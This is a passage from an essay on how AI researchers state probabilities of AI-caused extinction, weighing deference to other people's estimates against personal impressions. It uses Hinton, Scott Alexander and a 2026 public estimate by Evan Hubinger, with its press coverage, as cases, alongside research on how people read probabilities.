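The most obvious check is whether a speaker gives the same number in private. Nothing in *My AI Opinions* suggests that Alexander gives his friends a higher one, but public writing is poor evidence about private conversations. Hinton gave METR's specialists the same 10% to 20% range he has given broadcasters, but he also told the specialists that he thought the risk was more than 50%, which broadcasters usually didn't hear. He seems to fail the check if that higher number is compared with his broadcast estimate. A fair comparison would use his adjusted estimate in both settings, and there is no sign that those differ.

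The check can also wrongly clear someone. Bensinger's imagined forecaster, who has talked herself into 5% because 25% would be embarrassing, will tell her closest friends 5%. A forecaster may also have honest reasons to keep something private. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing towards earlier dates, and that he would take it into account properly once he knew more. His readers could not judge the information, but they knew that it existed and that it would probably move his estimate earlier.

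Alexander identifies the people he defers to more clearly than Hinton, who referred only to "everybody I know". For his dates, Alexander names the project and chooses between two of its members, although he doesn't say how much weight he gives them. For p(doom), he describes two broad groups and gives them equal weight. Because the people he names publish their estimates, readers can also check whether he follows them when their forecasts change, which Hinton's readers can't do. When Lifland's forecast moved sharply earlier in November 2026, Alexander's estimate of 2034 should have moved earlier too, unless he had found a reason to stop trusting Lifland or agreed with critics such as Tadepalli.

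But a speaker can name respectable advisers and still have chosen them because of the answer they give. Alexander could have chosen Lifland for his "cowardly" reasons, in which case his other two reasons would honestly describe why the choice felt right. Hinton's vagueness doesn't prove much against him either, since few people could list everyone whose opinion has influenced them, let alone assign weights.

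A person who defers because other people's opinions are evidence should adopt more alarming estimates as readily as less alarming ones. Lifland passes this test fairly clearly, since he moved one milestone later and another earlier, though he was correcting a model rather than deferring. Alexander's record is mixed. He took the less alarming date when choosing between Lifland and Kokotajlo, and he left some probability for dates after 2045 partly because some intelligent people consider them possible. But he refused to lower his p(doom) to 12%, even though he had a simple calculation that would have justified it. He also declined to move towards ordinary people's lower estimates, although he could easily have presented that as modesty.

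Hinton's one known adjustment was downwards. This is weak evidence of bias, because anyone whose impression is higher than most of their colleagues' will move down if they defer at all. Likewise, Yann LeCun would have to move up if he deferred. The direction of someone's adjustments is a useful check for bias only if they have adjusted on several questions and started below their colleagues on some of them. For example, one could ask Hinton about a danger he considers less likely than his colleagues do, and see whether he raises his estimate.

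Hinton most clearly passes the test of whether a speaker will state his impression. He volunteered it to METR, along with the reason he doesn't usually give it. He didn't mention it to Nicholas Thompson a year later, but Thompson didn't ask whether he had adjusted his figure. Alexander calls his view on alignment his own "ignorant opinion", which in effect states an impression. He doesn't say what dates he had in mind before he deferred, and he may not have had any. Someone who learned most of what he knows about a subject from a few forecasters can't easily work out what he would think without their conclusions. A speaker may therefore fail to state an impression because he never formed one, and a speaker who wanted to deceive could invent a mild one.

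All these checks depend on what speakers say and do, and speakers may not know their own motives. Alexander can't tell whether he keeps 20% because his objections to 12% are good or because 20% is convenient, and he knows his own mind better than any critic does. If he had never considered that convenience might be the reason, he would have made much the same public statements, but they would have contained less evidence against him.

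The AI Futures Project has tried to reduce this problem by choosing inputs without looking at the results, although Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his inputs for it. In August 2026 the project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed what they already believed. Kokotajlo guessed his inputs for three different methods without working out what they implied, and was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. Alexander could do something similar by writing down his estimates of the chance of a pause and of the risk with and without one, then publishing the resulting number, even if it was 18%.

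## Evan Hubinger's public estimate (September 2026)

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave his estimate in one sentence on X, which reached a far larger audience than the long blog post in which Scott Alexander explained his 20%. Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic and announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him as writing "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

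Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He added that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and he said this was "happening faster than we thought". That suggests his estimate had risen, but he gave no earlier figure for comparison. He clarified which systems he meant but did not explain how he had reached the number.

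Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). Another Fortune article (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023, and named Hubinger's public backing as one of the things that made Coxon's different. Some writers also attribute the 10% estimate to Coxon, but the parts of his thread quoted in the press contain no number. Coxon was also talking about the period to the end of the decade, which was about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years.

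### What "more than 10%" leaves open

Hubinger wrote "I personally think" right after a sentence about what "we" at Anthropic believe, so "personally" probably separates his view from his employer's rather than from his own deference-adjusted estimate. Still, the wording sounds like an independent impression, and he mentioned nobody who disagreed.

"More than 10%" is also only a lower limit, so it would be true of both an impression of 40% and an adjusted estimate of 15%. If it describes an adjusted estimate, and he adjusted as Liam Robins did, giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.88%, his impression would have to be above 24% if he averaged probabilities, or above 83% if he averaged log odds. Both thresholds would be higher for a forecast that matched his question, because the superforecasters were estimating a less extreme catastrophe over a longer period. If he instead gave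 60% of the weight to colleagues who averaged 20%, a linear average would be above 10% even if his impression were zero.

The second possibility is plausible. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced models, joined the exchange and wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Someone who defers to such colleagues will probably raise their estimate, so we can't assume that Hubinger's private reasoning is more alarming than his public figure.

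A lower limit can be true and still mislead. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a speaker to be as informative as the conversation requires. If a man with six children says he has "more than two", he has told the truth, but people will guess three or four. Someone who hears "more than 10%" will guess perhaps 12% or 15%, because a speaker who believed 60% could have said "more than half". If Hubinger believed 60%, his statement would have much the same effect as softening. Rob Bensinger had made the same complaint about Holden Karnofsky's "at least 10%" for early AI.

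News coverage soon dropped even the "more than". Maxwell (2026), published the next day, turned the lower bound into a point estimate in its headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. The article's summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the post as other outlets quoted it. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, speaking on the BBC, called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate".

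### Gaffe, marketing or threat

Most commentators treated the post as either a disastrous slip or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anthropic was then weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that extinction warnings can also advertise how powerful the technology is. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called the danger a story that the AI industry had imposed. The computer scientist Cal Newport took Hubinger at his word and was angrier as a result. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he found the replies to Coxon more shocking than the resignation.

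The marketing charge implies that AI companies state a higher risk than they believe. Coxon's thread made the opposite accusation, of strategic softening. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he had heard the same people express fear privately. The dispute over Open Philanthropy lacked evidence that anyone gave a higher estimate in private than in public. Coxon's account doesn't supply it, because he named nobody and gave no figures, and someone who believes the risk is 10% can sound more frightened in private without holding a higher estimate there.

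Before Coxon resigned, the AI researcher David Krueger had answered the marketing theory in testimony to Canada's parliament. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he called the idea of a corporate stunt "demonstrably false" because the worry is decades old and predates OpenAI and Anthropic. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. The worry's age shows that nobody invented it to sell chatbots, but a company could still benefit from an old and sincere worry. Axios reported that its journalists had talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly spooked, which fits sincere worry better than a marketing campaign.

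People could call the post a gaffe without thinking it was false, since a remark can embarrass a company because the employee meant it. If colleagues and investors were surprised to hear an Anthropic team leader say aloud what he believed, that slightly supports Coxon's claim that such people usually phrase their views more gently.

### Whether anyone is qualified to say 10%

Other critics accepted that Hubinger was sincere but objected to the number. Jake Gold, a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure, argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that a probability implies expertise and evidence, and that Hubinger had neither. Gold thinks most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it as an expert estimate, comparable to an epidemiologist's forecast. But epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic could draw on earlier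 outbreaks and well-tested biology, whereas nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI. Hubinger had also finished college only in 2019. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without giving a figure.

Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who designs computers, made the argument from trust. As a student, he and some friends pranked a crowded computer lab by announcing that a virus was spreading. People pulled out cables and lost their term papers, and some refused to believe him when he confessed. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) concluded that the public can't check most technical claims and has to trust specialists, so specialists must be most careful when they raise an alarm. He also found the claim itself implausible, because machines can act in the physical world only as far as people let them.

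Cantrill called Coxon "more vector than index case", meaning that Coxon had probably caught the fear from somebody else. Cantrill wrote that as the fear spreads, the number of frightened experts itself becomes a kind of evidence. He thinks the shared opinion is wrong, and he is describing the problem of double counting.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, raised a similar worry in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thought many employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, were out of touch, and that living among people who share a "religious energy" would distort anybody's forecasts. Still, he defended Coxon's good faith and credited Hubinger with at least defining the event clearly, since "kill all humans" is hard to misread. Lambert called estimating annihilation useless, but he made an estimate himself when he put the probability of complete extinction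 too low to be worth discussing.

Gold's objection also applies equally to low and high estimates. If nobody is qualified to say 10%, nobody is qualified to say 0.1% either, and a government that does nothing is acting as though the lower figure were right. But the objection does give a reason to prefer an adjusted estimate, because the less someone's expertise is worth on a question, the less weight their own impression should get against everyone else's.

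Hubinger is also much better qualified to judge one part of his claim than the rest. His job is to know whether Anthropic can align a superintelligent system, and he said that it had no plan for doing so. To reach an estimate of more than 10%, he also had to judge how soon such a system will exist, whether governments would step in, and how an AI could kill everyone, which, as GDN Online noted, he did not explain. A listener who shares Gold's doubts could reasonably take the missing plan very seriously while giving the percentage little weight.

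### How people hear probabilities

Gold gave no data on how ordinary people understand "10%". In a study published in 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. Many Europeans thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. People could similarly misread a 10% chance that everybody dies as a prediction that a tenth of people will die. Nicholas Thompson took care to rule out that misreading when he interviewed Hinton.

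Using words instead of a number doesn't solve the problem. David Budescu and colleagues tested the terms that the IPCC uses for degrees of likelihood, such as "very likely" for more than 90%. Readers consistently interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and their interpretations varied widely. One writer in the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* thinks most people should give a range, something like "somewhere between X and Y%", because a single figure suggests more precision than they have and a word means different things to different people.

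In a 2022 paper, *Combining Probability Forecasts: 60% and 60% Is 60%, but Likely and Likely Is Very Likely*, Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig studied how people combine several forecasts. When two advisers each gave a number, participants tended to average them. When both advisers used a word, participants were more inclined to add the forecasts together and become surer than either adviser. If people combine warnings about AI risk the same way, researchers who followed Gold's advice and dropped their numbers could make Cantrill's contagion worse, because each new warning would seem to add to the last. However, the experiments used words such as "likely" and "unlikely", and it isn't clear whether hearing several experts say that AI "could" kill them would raise or lower people's estimates.

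Michael Smithson reported in 1999 that people generally prefer two sources who agree on a vague answer to two who give precise but conflicting ones, and that they trust the conflicting sources less. An expert whose figure already allows for disagreement may therefore seem more credible than one who leaves the audience to discover the disagreement. Since seeking credibility would be a poor reason to adjust an estimate, there is good reason to check whether an expert who did adjust had that motive.

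None of these experiments presented people with two numbers from the same person, and none was about AI. We therefore can't tell from them whether viewers who heard "35% by my own reasoning, 15% after allowing for other people" would remember both numbers, average them or decide that the speaker was confused. Researchers could find out at little expense by showing different groups of viewers the impression alone, the adjusted figure alone or both, then asking what the speaker believes and what other experts think.

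### What the public needs from one expert

Impressions are most useful to people who collect many of them, and hardly anyone who read Hubinger's post was going to do that. A nurse who reads it wants to know how worried to be. She has never heard of the superforecasters whose views she could average with his, so she will take his number as advice. Axios compared his statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. It suggested that among AI researchers, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but outsiders hear a safety alarm. An expert whose number will be heard as an alarm should give the one he would act on himself. For most people who think other opinions are evidence, that is the estimate adjusted for those opinions.

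On the other hand, the nurse may be interested in Hubinger's view because he works with models that the public can't use yet and has spent years trying to control them. If his figure is mostly an average of other people's, it loses the information that only he could supply. She may also trust his judgement of AI but not his judgement of economists, forecasters and rival researchers, and an adjusted estimate requires her to trust both. Surveys already report what those other groups think, and a journalist can present the results alongside his impression.

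The argument for publishing personal impressions depends on somebody else reporting the disagreement fairly, which a journalist may not do. Axios set Hubinger's "more than 10%" next to Hinton's 10% to 20%, Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20% and Dario Amodei's 25%, all from people known for their warnings. It listed no low estimate, though the Forecasting Research Institute had published several that year, including the superforecasters' 0.88%. Someone who read only that article would have concluded that Hubinger's figure was at the low end of informed opinion.

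The argument for the adjusted figure also has a weak premise, that the public hears only one expert. Within three days it heard Hubinger, Marks, Hinton and Paul Christiano, who announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety committee and warned that "most people could die". If all of them had adjusted towards one another, the audience would have mistaken one shared estimate for four separate ones. An adjusted figure serves the nurse well on the first day, but by the third she would have been better off with each expert's own impression, or with a reporter who asked each of them how much they had relied on the others.

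A second sentence would meet most of these needs. Hubinger could have written, with his actual figures in place of these, "I'd bet on 15%, because many able people think the risk is much lower. Going only by my own reasoning, I'd say 35%." That takes about twenty-five words. The usual objection is that headline writers will drop half of it, as campaigners did when they cut off a quotation from Hinton before the word "but".

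Hubinger's added statement that present models are low risk is a fair test of whether news coverage keeps a qualification. Fox LA quoted it in full, GDN Online put it in the second sentence of its report, and Maxwell mentioned it in her summary. The headline and summary of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left it out, and none of the other headlines included it. A qualification therefore seems to reach people who read the article but not those who see only the headline. If Hubinger had given two estimates, headline readers would be no worse off than with one, unless editors picked the more dramatic figure. A speaker who expects that can put both figures in one short sentence, which is harder to cut, though the word "more" was cut even from a three-word phrase.

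Splitting the estimate might help the nurse more than either number. The writer who recommended ranges also wants people to separate the chance of doom if somebody builds superintelligence soon with present methods from the overall chance. Hubinger's 10% could mean that he thinks superintelligence is nearly certain to arrive within the decade (a 90% chance) and will probably turn out all right (an 11% chance that it kills everyone). It could also mean that he thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive by then (a 15% chance that it does) but would probably kill everyone if it did (a 67% chance). Another participant objected that methods will have changed by then, and that people will quote the conditional figure as a forecast.

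### Declining to give a number

Eliezer Yudkowsky would prefer that people not ask for p(doom), and he gives five objections to it in a thread reproduced in the same LessWrong discussion. First, the figure should depend on what people do about the danger. Second, people with the same number may have completely different ideas of how the world works. Third, people may have only a rough sense of the odds, and forcing it into a percentage may damage it. Fourth, most people lack the calibration training that would make their number meaningful. Fifth, in practice people use the number as a badge, like an astrological sign, which makes it harder to think calmly about the underlying questions.

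He suggests asking for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. By that standard, Coxon was more informative than Hubinger, because he wrote that avoiding a global race may require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Readers can dispute that proposal in ways they can't dispute an estimate of "more than 10%".

Other participants found Yudkowsky's question harder to answer than the one it replaces. One asked whose policy he meant, since a treaty, a national law and an agreement among laboratories differ greatly, and why it must be a single policy. Another pointed out that any policy leaves some risk, so the answer still involves a probability and depends on whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 10% or to 1%. A third compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France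 in the next 50 years. A participant who works on preventing AI takeover thought it would be "crazy" never to give a bottom-line estimate, although he mostly uses estimates that assume a particular situation and response.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, declined to give his p(doom) when an interviewer asked for it. He said he had little confidence in any figure he could give, and that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the numbers seem more important than they are. Refusing avoids the choice between a personal impression and a deference-adjusted estimate, and it misleads nobody if the person really has no stable estimate. But the interviewer still has to write something, and a answer without a number can be hard to interpret. When Hinton said "not inconceivable" in 2023, readers had to guess whether he meant 1% or 50%. Someone who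 wanted to hide an alarming estimate would also refuse, though Nanda's stated reason applies equally to a reassuring one.

### Combining policies instead of probabilities

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the adjusted estimate is usually the wrong thing to calculate. *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo 2022) starts with a student deciding whether to apply to MIT. One worldview implies that she would very likely get in and very likely regret going. Another implies that she has almost no chance of getting in but would be happy there. If she averages the two on each question, she gets a medium chance of a medium-good outcome and decides to apply, even though under either worldview she shouldn't put much effort into applying.

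The same thing can happen with AI risk. Suppose a minister is considering a safety programme and gives equal weight to two groups. The alarmed group puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% and thinks the programme would prevent a quarter of it, cutting the risk by 10 percentage points. The sceptics put the risk at 1%, but think a catastrophe would be easy to prevent and that the programme would remove 80% of the danger, a cut of 0.8 points. If the minister averages the risk estimates and the effectiveness estimates separately, she gets a risk of 20.5%, of which the programme removes 52.5%. That cuts the risk by 10.8 points, which is more than either group expects. The average of the two groups' conclusions is 5.4 points.

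Ngo would have the minister ask each group what to do and combine their advice. He imagines a parliament in which each worldview's representatives have votes in proportion to how useful their advice has been, and use them on the decisions they care about most. The alarmed group might give up its say over how schools use AI in return for a large say over the training of the most powerful models. If the decision is about a budget, the minister can simply give each group a share. Ngo thinks this approach would also be healthier for a research community, because people would develop and explain their own views instead of deferring to others who are deferring to them.

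A defender of adjusted estimates can reply that the minister averaged carelessly. If she keeps each group's answers together, she gets a 20.5% risk, of which the programme removes about 26%, for the correct gain of 5.4 points. Ngo answers that people mostly use the careless version, and that the careful one becomes unworkable when groups disagree about what is valuable as well as about what will happen. He is surely right about the public, since someone who hears only "15%" can't know which beliefs about solutions went with it.

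Ngo acknowledges several difficulties with his method. It is harder to judge how good someone's advice has been than how accurate their predictions were, because people follow only a little of the advice they get. A full negotiation between worldviews would require understanding how each relates to the others, and his method is for people who don't have time for that. Some decisions also don't allow a compromise, though Ngo considers this mainly a problem for toy examples, since real choices usually have many options. Whether to ban superintelligence, a decision that Hubinger's post pushed into politics, may be an exception. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban. A country can't ban superintelligence in proportion to the votes of people who fear it, although it could slow or temporarily pause development.

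The minister also still has to set how many votes each group gets, so she must decide whom to trust, as Robins did when he chose 60%. But under Ngo's approach, she would instead ask Hubinger for his own full, unadjusted view of the danger and what he thinks the government should do about it. His post gave neither a definite number nor a policy.
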